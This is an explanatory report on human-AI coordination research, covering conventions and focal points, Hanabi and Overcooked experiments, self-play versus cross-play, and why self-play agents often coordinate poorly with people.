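# Convention-following versus individually optimal play in human-AI coordination experiments

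## Shared-reward games, conventions and how partners are tested

Research on human-AI coordination studies how well trained programs work with people towards a shared goal. Its best-known finding is that a program can play almost perfectly with a copy of itself but poorly with people. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) recruited board-game players to play the card game Hanabi with a program. It averaged 9.15 out of 25 with them, compared with 23.99 with a copy of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported the same pattern in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

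Both are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, so no one gains from another's mistake. Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a human's mistake only helps the program. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees. In the zero-sum tree, the program plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but the human chooses badly and the program gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, the program chooses a branch worth 8 points if the human makes the matching move. The human makes a different move, and both get 1 point, the worst result available. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why programs trained only against other programs could beat human experts at Go, and why the same training method gives disappointing results when the human is a teammate.

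A policy is a rule that gives a player's action for everything the player may have seen so far, and a joint policy is one such rule for each player. For two players, J(π¹, π²) is the average score when the first follows π¹ and the second follows π². A best response to π² is any π¹ that maximizes J(π¹, π²). This definition takes π² as given, even if the real partner plays differently.

### Conventions and focal points

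Two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and crash otherwise. A safe pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0. If one driver thinks the other will keep right with probability p, then keeping right has an expected score of p and keeping left has an expected score of 1 − p. The best response therefore depends entirely on what the other driver is likely to do.

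A convention here is one of several workable patterns of joint behaviour, which each player follows because the others are expected to follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) explains, Lewis counts a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation as a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must be an alternative regularity that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it instead. These conditions must be common knowledge, meaning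 that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States meets these conditions, with driving on the left as the alternative.

Lewis's definition requires every convention to have a possible alternative, which makes all conventions arbitrary in his sense, but some are harder to guess than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The coordination experiments depend on the most arbitrary conventions, where another convention would have worked equally well and a stranger cannot work out the chosen one from the rules of the game. From here on, this report uses "arbitrary convention" in that stronger sense.

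The word "convention" also means less when applied to a trained program. Lewis's drivers have expectations and preferences about one another, whereas a neural network may produce regular behaviour without representing any agreement. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which set up Hanabi as a research problem, uses "convention" for the parts of a policy that depend on each other, such as a signal and the reply to it, and describes this as a convenient abstraction.

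The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people who cannot talk first coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out from the rest. He asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York City on a given day if they could not arrange it, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. The payoffs are no higher for that answer than for any other matching choice. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Schelling explained that it came from what the respondents had in common. Many were students in New England in the 1950s, when most colleges there were single-sex, couples met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer.

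A focal point therefore works only between people who share the relevant background. Drivers who know which country they are in know which side of the road to use. Robots may have no such precedent. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. A robot that trains with copies of itself will settle on one side at random, so two robots from separate training runs will crash half the time.

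### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, for a maximum of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own.

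On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A played card goes on its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card.

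A team has too few hint tokens to fully describe every card it wants to play. Bard and colleagues calculate that it can give at most 29 hints in a game, while describing all 25 of those cards would take both a colour and a rank for each. One hint can cover several cards, but good teams still need hints to convey more than their literal content.

In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack is already past 1. If a teammate pointed out both 1s, the player would not know which to play, so the teammate points out the red card instead. The hint itself reveals only the color, so the card could be any red card from 1 to 5. But the player can infer that the teammate probably used a hint token on it now because it is playable. Since no red card has been played yet, a playable red card must be the red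 1. The player may even infer that one of the other cards is an unplayable 1, because otherwise the teammate would probably have named the rank.

Experienced players take this further with a move they call the finesse. Suppose players A, B and C take turns in that order. A tells C about a 2, which is the red 2 and not yet playable. C will probably take it for the white 2, which is playable, and play it. B can see C's hand and notices that A's hint will cause a mistake. The only sensible reason for A to give it is that B holds the red 1, probably as the newest card, and should play it first. If B does so, C's red 2 becomes playable, and one token has led to two cards being played. If B does not infer this, C plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

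Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners, in their first game, start signalling playable cards and acting on partial hints. The signals that programs develop in training can be much harder to guess. In one of their training runs, an agent used a colour hint to mean that the partner could probably discard their fourth card. In another run of the same method, the agent used the different colours to indicate which card to play. Each convention works when an agent plays with copies of itself, but can't be derived from the rules of the game.

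Hanabi scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers count lost games in the same way, and not all do. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Bard and colleagues follow that rule, as do Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a more recent Hanabi benchmark. Hu and colleagues, like much of the earlier research, let the team keep the points it had when it lost its last life. Bard and colleagues expect the choice to matter little between copies of the same agent, which do not misread each other, but found that it matters considerably between unfamiliar partners. The average of 9.15 quoted above comes from 20 games, 85% of which ended with all lives lost. Only three games would have scored anything under the published rules, so the average could not have been higher than 3.75.

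### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues based their test on the video game Overcooked, in which players run a kitchen together. In their version, played on a small grid, players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps, take the soup out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. At every timestep, a player moves in one of four directions, stays put or interacts with the object in front of them. Carroll and colleagues scored 400 timesteps of play.

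Hanabi is hard because some information is hidden from each player, whereas in Overcooked both players can see the whole kitchen and the difficulty is sharing it. One cook may block the other's way, or both may go for the same onion. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts that pose different versions of this problem. In Cramped Room, there is so little space that players easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to get past each other between opposite corners, much like the two drivers. Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is better than carrying them round it, but this works only if the partner is there to pick them up. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a kitchen in which different jobs are quick, so a pair does better by dividing the work accordingly.

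### Who plays with whom

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. The self-play score is the J defined earlier, for a joint policy whose parts have trained together. Cross-play tests an agent with partners it did not train with. If A and B are joint policies from separate training runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write their cross-play score as

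XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²)],

where A¹ is the first player's part of A and B² is the second player's part of B. The formula averages over the two ways of seating a player from each pair. The gap between self-play and cross-play then measures how far the agents depend on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

The usual version is inter-seed cross-play, in which researchers train one method with several random seeds and pair the resulting agents. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance events in a training run, so the same code with a new seed can produce a different policy. When Bard and colleagues did something like this with ten agents from one method and one from another, every agent scored 20 or more in two-player games with its own copy, but some scored almost nothing with any other agent. They scored a lost game as zero, which makes the contrast look as large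 as possible. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) uses the term inter-algorithm cross-play for a broader test that draws the partners from other training methods.

Inter-seed cross-play is easy to run, but all the partners come from one team's code, which could inflate the scores. Wolski and colleagues checked for this using other-play, a method meant to keep agents from making choices that a stranger could not guess. They varied its technical details in 22 ways, trained eight seeds of each variant and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one, which is no meaningful difference. This is reassuring for other-play, but the study covered only one game, Yokai, and one team wrote all the variants.

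Researchers study two problems involving partners who have never met, and often conflate them. The older is ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can collaborate with "previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. They compare this to a pick-up football game, in which a good player works out within minutes whether the team lacks a goalkeeper. To test a candidate agent, they proposed replacing a random member of a competent team with it, repeating this over many teams and tasks, and comparing its total score with that of a rival that filled the same places. The teammates may have been built by anyone in any way, and the candidate has to work with them as they are. If a teammate's policy is fixed, the candidate should learn it and play a best response. The ad hoc test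 that Bard and colleagues recommend for Hanabi allows such learning by first showing the agent ten games that its future teammates played among themselves.

Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate with an independently developed partner at their first meeting. The agents have no time to learn, so each arrives with a finished policy. The partner is not arbitrary, however, because its designers were also preparing for strangers. Hu and colleagues let the designers agree on a learning algorithm but not on the policies it produces. Treutlein and colleagues proposed a stricter version in which designers may share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds.

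The two problems can have different right answers in the same game. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine by chance. An ad hoc agent whose teammates come from that population should guess among the nine, for an average of about 0.11 points, because those teammates never pull the tenth. Two designers who are each preparing for a stranger should choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that differs from all the others, and they will score 0.9 every time.

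Human players have not agreed to any training method, so playing with them is a form of ad hoc teamwork, as Dizdarević and colleagues classify it. Zero-shot methods help only to the extent that people also avoid choices a stranger could not guess. Hu and colleagues regard good cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, but their own data show that it is not sufficient. Their program averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, but 9.15 with people.

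## What "optimal" means when success depends on a partner

The Hanabi program that did poorly with people got a nearly perfect score when playing with a copy of itself, so it was close to optimal in one sense. That score doesn't show that it played optimally with people, because the best policy in a common-payoff game depends on what the partner does. Researchers use "optimal" in three senses.

A joint policy is optimal if no other joint policy scores higher when both players follow it. Self-play aims for this. Hu and colleagues write its objective as

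π* = arg max J(π¹, π²),

where the maximum is over both players' policies at once. In effect, the designer gets to choose the partner's behaviour as well as the agent's. A policy can also be optimal against the partner its designers assumed, such as a statistical model of human play. In that case the partner's policy is fixed and the designers choose only the agent's. Finally, a policy can be optimal against the partner it actually has. Designers who don't know that partner can only aim for this by making an assumption and hoping that it is accurate.

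In their Overcooked experiments, Carroll and colleagues trained one agent in self-play and another with a model of human play. They made the model by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning that copies the actions recorded in human games. They tested both agents with a human proxy, a program that stands in for people and was cloned from a separate set of human games. They also trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself, so that its assumed and actual partners were the same.

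Even the gold standard agent scored less with the human proxy than two self-play agents scored together, because the proxy did not play as well as a trained agent. The self-play agent scored much lower still with the proxy, and struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. So when a self-play agent's score drops with a human partner, part of the drop comes from the human's weaker play, and no agent could avoid it. Only the rest, which a better-suited agent would have avoided, counts against the self-play agent.

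In self-play, the assumed partner is a copy of the agent, so a jointly optimal policy is also a best response to that partner. The experiments then replace the copy with a different partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch between the training objective and the evaluation.

### An example with two conventions

Suppose two players each choose A or B. They score 8 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The jointly optimal policy is for both to choose B, and an agent that assumes its partner is a copy of itself will choose B.

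Now suppose the actual partner plays A with probability p. Playing A earns 8p on average, and playing B earns 10(1 − p). A is better when 8p > 10(1 − p), or p > 5/9. With a partner who plays A 90% of the time, A earns 7.2 on average and B earns 1.

The agent that plays B expected 10 points but gets 1, a drop of 9. Even the best response to this partner earns only 7.2, so no choice could have earned 2.8 of those points. The agent lost the other 6.2 by playing B instead of the best response.

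### Why the same assumption does little harm in Go

Programs for chess, Go and poker also train against copies of themselves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that when self-play converges in a two-player zero-sum game, it finds a policy with the best possible worst case. On average, the policy scores at least as well against any other opponent as it does against a perfect one. In Carroll and colleagues' zero-sum game tree, the human's mistake raised the program's score to 7 from an expected 3. A policy tailored to the human's weaknesses might win by more in other games, but no opponent can push the self-play policy's score below 3.

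In a common-payoff game, by contrast, the expected score is the most that any pair can earn, so a partner who does something unexpected can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. In the common-payoff tree, such a partner lowered the program's score from the expected 8 to 1.

Optimal policies in two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable, as Treutlein and colleagues point out. Two programs that have learned different optimal policies can play each other without either doing worse because of the difference. In common-payoff games, optimal policies may fail completely when paired. If A and B both scored 10 in the example above, both conventions would be optimal, but a player who had learned one would score 0 with a player who had learned the other.

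An agent could also guarantee itself a minimum average score in the common-payoff game. In the original example, it would do this by playing A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, which averages about 4.4 points whatever its partner does. That is a poor result with almost any partner whose habits the agent could have learned.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need each other's support, and in the "no-press" variant they can communicate only through their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) discusses DORA, an earlier self-play program. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player zero-sum version without any human data, but in the full game it played poorly with agents other than itself. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even infinite computing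 power would not solve this problem. For example, a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### From "optimal in self-play" to "worse with people"

This does not prove that a self-play agent will do worse than another agent would with the same people. For that to follow, four more things must be true: the game has several good but incompatible conventions, training settles on one of them regardless of what people do, people use a different one, and people do not adjust in time.

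In some games, it is easy to confirm that several good conventions exist. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten agents to reach goals on a grid without colliding. Across 20 training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. In another of their games, a speaker used 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, all equally good.

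The premise is weaker in Overcooked. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents from separate training runs can fail together even when their conventions are compatible. In its example game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, depending on the animal, so Bob can always tell which animal Alice saw. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned to interpret only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all the self-play Alices.

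Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten in self-play where each episode started from one of a varied set of kitchen situations. They collected those situations by letting the agents play with each other, but each agent still trained only with a copy of itself. The table shows the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the five original layouts.

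| Layout | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap after varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with, probably because they allow few good strategies. In Forced Coordination, wider experience removed most of the gap, which suggests that the agents had been failing in unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failures in Overcooked. That seems too strong for Coordination Ring, where more than half of the gap remained and they themselves suspect that the existence of two equally good strategies contributes to it.

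They then built new layouts in which arbitrary conventions clearly do matter. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook but incurs a penalty, or signal it without a penalty, for instance by putting an ingredient on a particular counter. Self-play agents learned to use the penalty-free signals. They averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with agents from other runs. Varied starts raised the average with agents from other runs only to −17.

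Self-play training can settle on a convention without regard to people. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with one self-play method, varying only the random seed and the network structure. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. Adding a second training task, predicting whether a card was playable, raised the average with each other to 17.65 and hardly changed self-play scores. The choice of convention can therefore be close to random, but how random depends on the training method.

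The convention that self-play reaches is not always random. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which players choose between a safe reward and a larger one that requires both of them. Two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Hunting together pays more, but an agent that tries it early in training gets nothing, because its partner has not yet learned to hunt. None of their ordinary self-play runs found the hunting convention. Self-play can therefore miss the jointly optimal policy it is meant to find, and it can favour the conventions that are easiest to learn. People might favour the same ones, but the training does not ensure this.

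In Hanabi, it is partly true that people use a different convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, analysed 425 two-player games from an online platform whose community teaches the H-group conventions, a written set of agreed meanings for hints. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. Human players' cards failed 26 percentage points less often than these probabilities predicted. The researchers attribute the difference to conventions, although cards would also fail less often if partners simply tended to hint playable ones.

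They made the same calculation for agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that produces a series of agents. The first reads hints only literally, and each later one may read more into them. People and agents both met 21 kinds of situation often enough to compare. In 11 of these, the human figure was higher than every agent's. In the other ten, the second agent in the series was already within about 4 points of the human figures on average. The differences were largest for hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, the idea behind the finesse. With colour hints of this kind, human players beat the literal prediction by 61 points and the most advanced agents by 14.

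These players and agents differed most in a small set of moves, which made up only about 4% of the human plays. But even rare misreadings can do serious harm in a game that ends after three mistakes. Players who have studied a written system are not typical of people in general. Off-belief learning discourages arbitrary signals, so ordinary self-play agents may differ more from people.

In Overcooked, people sometimes have no fixed convention for an agent to conflict with. Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents in Coordination Ring usually acted as if everyone would go round the kitchen in one particular direction. People were happy with either direction, but the agents could cope with only one and kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

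People often adjust to a partner's habits. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept trying to take the same route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The human proxy could not learn in this way. Carroll and colleagues think this is one reason the self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy.

Hu and colleagues gave their Hanabi players much less chance to adjust. Each person played one game with each of two programs and knew nothing about how either worked. A Hanabi player who misreads a signal may also lose a life before finding out what it meant, whereas two Overcooked players who bump into each other lose only a few timesteps. The four premises are much more likely to all hold for Hanabi than for the original Overcooked layouts.

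### When following a convention is the best response

With a reliable partner, following a convention is often optimal, though people sometimes describe the two as alternatives. A convention is strict if each player's part is the only best response to the other's. In the example above, both playing A is a strict convention, because with a partner who always plays A, playing A earns 8 and playing B earns nothing. An agent that plays A with this partner therefore gives up no points to be predictable. Lerer and Peysakhovich define their agent's task as finding a best response to the convention of the group it will join. Hu and colleagues likewise remark that if designers could accurately predict people, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response.

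How reliable the partner has to be depends on the payoffs. If matching on A pays a and matching on B pays b, then A is better when the probability p that the partner plays A is greater than b/(a + b). With payoffs of 8 for A and 10 for B, the threshold is 5/9. If B paid 72 instead, the partner would have to play A more than 90% of the time for A to be better.

The convention also has to be strict. In the button-and-bulb game, Alice gains nothing by pressing the button most people press, because a competent Bob can interpret any button.

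Recent Hanabi results fit this account. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents a description of the conventions human players use. The agents then outscored earlier methods when paired with an existing program, the Will-Hanabi bot.

Following a convention is different from imitating a partner. If one cook usually fetches onions and the other serves, a new partner for the first cook should serve. An imitator also copies people's mistakes and may fail in situations its examples did not cover. In the symbol game of Lerer and Peysakhovich, copying recorded behaviour produced a good speaker, which only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. The same approach failed badly for the listener, which also has to navigate to the landmark. In Carroll and colleagues' tests with the proxy, the imitating agent usually scored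 between the self-play agent and the agent that had learned a best response to a human model.

Bakhtin and colleagues put imitation and reward-seeking on one scale. In their Diplomacy program, each player maximizes

expected reward − λ × (distance from human play),

where the distance measures how far the player's policy is from one that imitates people. A player with a large λ mostly imitates, and a player with a small λ mostly pursues reward. The program assumes that λ varies among the other players, but uses a small λ for its own moves. It can therefore expect human-like behaviour from others and respond to it without copying it. Two versions of the program had the highest average scores in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, among participants who played more than two games. Diplomacy players also compete, though, so the scores do not measure coordination alone.

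### Where a real conflict remains

An agent may be wrong about which convention its partner follows. If it expects its partner to play A 90% of the time but the partner does so only 30% of the time, playing A earns 2.4 on average, while playing B would have earned 7. Carroll and colleagues encountered this problem with an agent that planned its moves using their model of human play. The agent got stuck in loops when its partner was the human proxy, a second model of human play, even though both models were built from the same kind of human data.

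Language models can make the same mistake without any training on the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on another cat-and-dog game. Alice sees the animal, and the pair scores 10 if Bob guesses it correctly and −10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean dog, and each treated its own reading as the usual one. Alice could have secured 5 points by removing the wall.

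A partner may also know the convention but make mistakes. If Bob misreads an agreed light signal with probability e, signalling earns 10(1 − e) − 10e = 10 − 20e on average. Once he errs more than a quarter of the time, Alice does better to pay for the wall, even with a good convention. In Overcooked, the efficient arrangement may be for the human to add the last onion while the agent fetches a dish. If the human has already set off for a dish, an agent that keeps to the arrangement will leave the pot unfilled. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that future partners all play their part in some stable convention, but Carroll and colleagues do not, because people make mistakes.

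Finally, both players may be able to move to a better convention. Two players who always choose A earn 8 per round, but could earn 10 by both choosing B. An agent that switches to B alone earns nothing that round, but it can earn more over many rounds if its partner notices and follows. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that an agent can always lead a single partner to the best joint action if that partner responds to the agent's last move, but may be unable to lead two. An agent trained only with partners who never change has no incentive to try leading. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, argue that such an agent will defer to its partner's convention, however poor.

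## Overcooked: self-play agents paired with people

Carroll and colleagues tested how much worse a self-play agent performs when its partner is a person, and whether a model of human play could reduce the loss. Their kitchens have since become a standard test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. The main result, that self-play agents cooperate poorly with people in these kitchens, has held up. The reason is less certain, because an agent can fail with a new partner even when their conventions do not clash.

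### Two models of human play

Training an agent takes millions of timesteps, far more than people could play, so Carroll and colleagues built models of human players. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs for about 1,200 timesteps at a time. They discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could score alone, which left 12 to 17 games for each layout.

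The researchers randomly split each layout's games into two groups, one for building the clone that agents could train with and one for building the human proxy used to test them. An agent that had only learned the clone's quirks would therefore not automatically do well in the tests.

Both models chose their moves based on 64 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. They sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. When paired with themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

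### Agents with and without human data

Three agents used no human data. The self-play agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn more reward. In population-based training, three reinforcement learners practised with one another, and the procedure periodically replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. The joint planner, which did not learn, computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, carried out its own first step, checked what its partner had done and planned again.

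The other three agents used the clone. The first was the clone itself, which imitated people. The second, the best-response agent, trained by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. In most layouts it started in self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do the work. The third, a human-aware planner, searched for the moves that would work best if its partner behaved like the clone.

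For comparison, the "gold standard" agents trained or planned with the proxy itself.

### Results with the human proxy

The population-trained agents had the same trouble with the proxy as the self-play agents did. The best-response agent outscored both and came closer to the gold standard.

The best-response agent also usually outscored the clone, which reproduced human habits as well as the data allowed. The best-response agent used those habits only to predict its partner and was free to play differently itself. In this comparison, knowing human conventions was usually more useful for predicting a partner than for deciding how to play.

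Planning was so slow that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two layouts. The joint planner scored even higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agent did, but fell far below the gold standard with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from a mistake about skill rather than a clash of conventions, since the planner assumed an efficient partner and the proxy moved much more slowly.

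The human-aware planner got stuck in loops with the proxy. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had removed all randomness from the models, so a pair that got stuck often stayed stuck until the end of the game. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did much better.

### Results with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or best-response. The best-response agent did better than the other two in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases, people scored higher with it than pairs of people did.

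Agent type had a significant effect in an analysis of variance (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the best-response agent outperformed both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

The evidence is weaker than it appears from those figures. The 224 observations are games rather than people, and five games by the same person are not independent. The researchers also removed 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, but in many, participants knew their partner was a program and experimented with it instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way. With all games included, the overall effect fell to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the advantage over the self-play agent just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06).

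The clone did not play with people, so the finding that a best response beats imitation comes only from games with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues expect the finding to hold with people in the layouts where the best-response agent outscored human pairs, because an imitator typically cannot do better than the players it copies.

The best-response agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. One likely reason is that people can adjust. Another is that the clone resembled the proxy more closely than it resembled a real person, though the clone still predicted people's moves much better than the self-play agents' own policies did. The best-response agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the clone being a very poor model of people in those layouts.

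### What went wrong in the kitchens

In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both pots, so an agent would wait for the person to serve the soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The best-response agent learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents stuck to one direction of travel. The best-response agent tended to adapt to the person's route when it was carrying onions, but when it was carrying a dish to collect a soup, it stuck to the shorter route even if the person was in the way.

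People's ability to adapt mainly helped the self-play agents, whose play was harder to get used to. The best-response agent could not learn to use this ability, because the clone it trained with never changed its behaviour.

These failures look like clashes of conventions, but they may also come from inexperience. Using only the top pot, or always going clockwise, works well if both players do it. However, an agent that never uses the bottom pot in training never sees that pot full, and an agent that always goes clockwise never meets a partner coming the other way. It may fail because it expects its partner to do something else, or because it has never learned what to do in that situation. Correcting its expectations requires more information about its partners, while overcoming inexperience requires practice in more situations, for which human data may be unnecessary.

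### Unfamiliar situations as a rival explanation

The clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so an agent that practises with it encounters a wider variety of situations. Carroll and colleagues themselves noted that this variety could explain the best-response agent's success, even if the clone's resemblance to people did not matter.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" considers it unlikely that self-play agents do poorly with people because the situations are unfamiliar, and gives two reasons. First, population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way had the same trouble. This is weak evidence, because three agents that train together can all settle into the same habits. Second, the joint planner can compute a plan from any situation, and it still lost many points with the human proxy. This is a better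 test, since unfamiliar situations cannot explain the planner's loss. But the planner overestimated its partner's speed, which explains much of the loss, so the result is little evidence about conventions.

Three members of the original team later tested for inexperience directly. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote short tests in which the right action is obvious. In one, the agent should deliver a finished soup that is sitting on a counter. In another, it should move because it is blocking its partner. In a third, it should take over the jobs of a partner who has stopped playing.

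None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on these tests. An agent with hand-designed planning rules passed 86% of the tests involving unusual situations and 95% of those that required it to cope with different kinds of partner, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. Conventions cannot explain an agent's failure to deliver a finished soup, because delivering it requires no agreement with anyone.

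Knott and colleagues also found that more varied starting situations raised the test scores but lowered the average reward in ordinary games. An agent's average reward therefore doesn't always show how well it handles rare situations.

### How much does wider experience help?

Gessler and colleagues tested the rival explanation more directly in the varied-starts experiment introduced earlier. Training ran in ten rounds. At the start of each round, every pairing of the ten agents played some games, and the researchers saved every tenth situation in a common pool. Each agent then practised with a copy of itself, starting each episode from a situation drawn at random from the pool.

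With varied starts, no pairing failed completely any more. In Coordination Ring, the average score with agents from other runs doubled, from 96 to 198. More than half of the gap to self-play remained because some agents also found a faster way to play with their own copies, which raised the self-play average from 214 to 269. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect differences in efficiency rather than in direction of travel.

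Gessler and colleagues therefore regard the original layouts as unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The experiment supports this for programs paired with other programs trained in the same way, but it did not include people, who differ more in skill and strategy. Gessler and colleagues accept that these differences made the original layouts a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork.

The size of the gap depends on how researchers train their agents, not just on the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap in Cramped Room, while Kang, Lee and colleagues found one of 66 points there (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026), even though both teams' agents scored almost the same when paired with their own copies.

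### Kitchens that require a convention

In the original layouts, both cooks can see everything, so each can work out a good joint plan from the current situation and carry out its own part. They fail only if their plans clash. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that this approach would no longer be enough. Each cook sees only the area within two cells, the correct recipe changes at random, and in the new layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

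They built two layouts for each of three coordination problems:

- **Grounded Coordination.** These are the layouts with the costly recipe button and the free but ambiguous signals.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. They could try out a signal, see whether the right dish resulted, and keep the meaning that worked.
- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can start the dish, and the ingredient it puts in the pot shows the other cook what to make.

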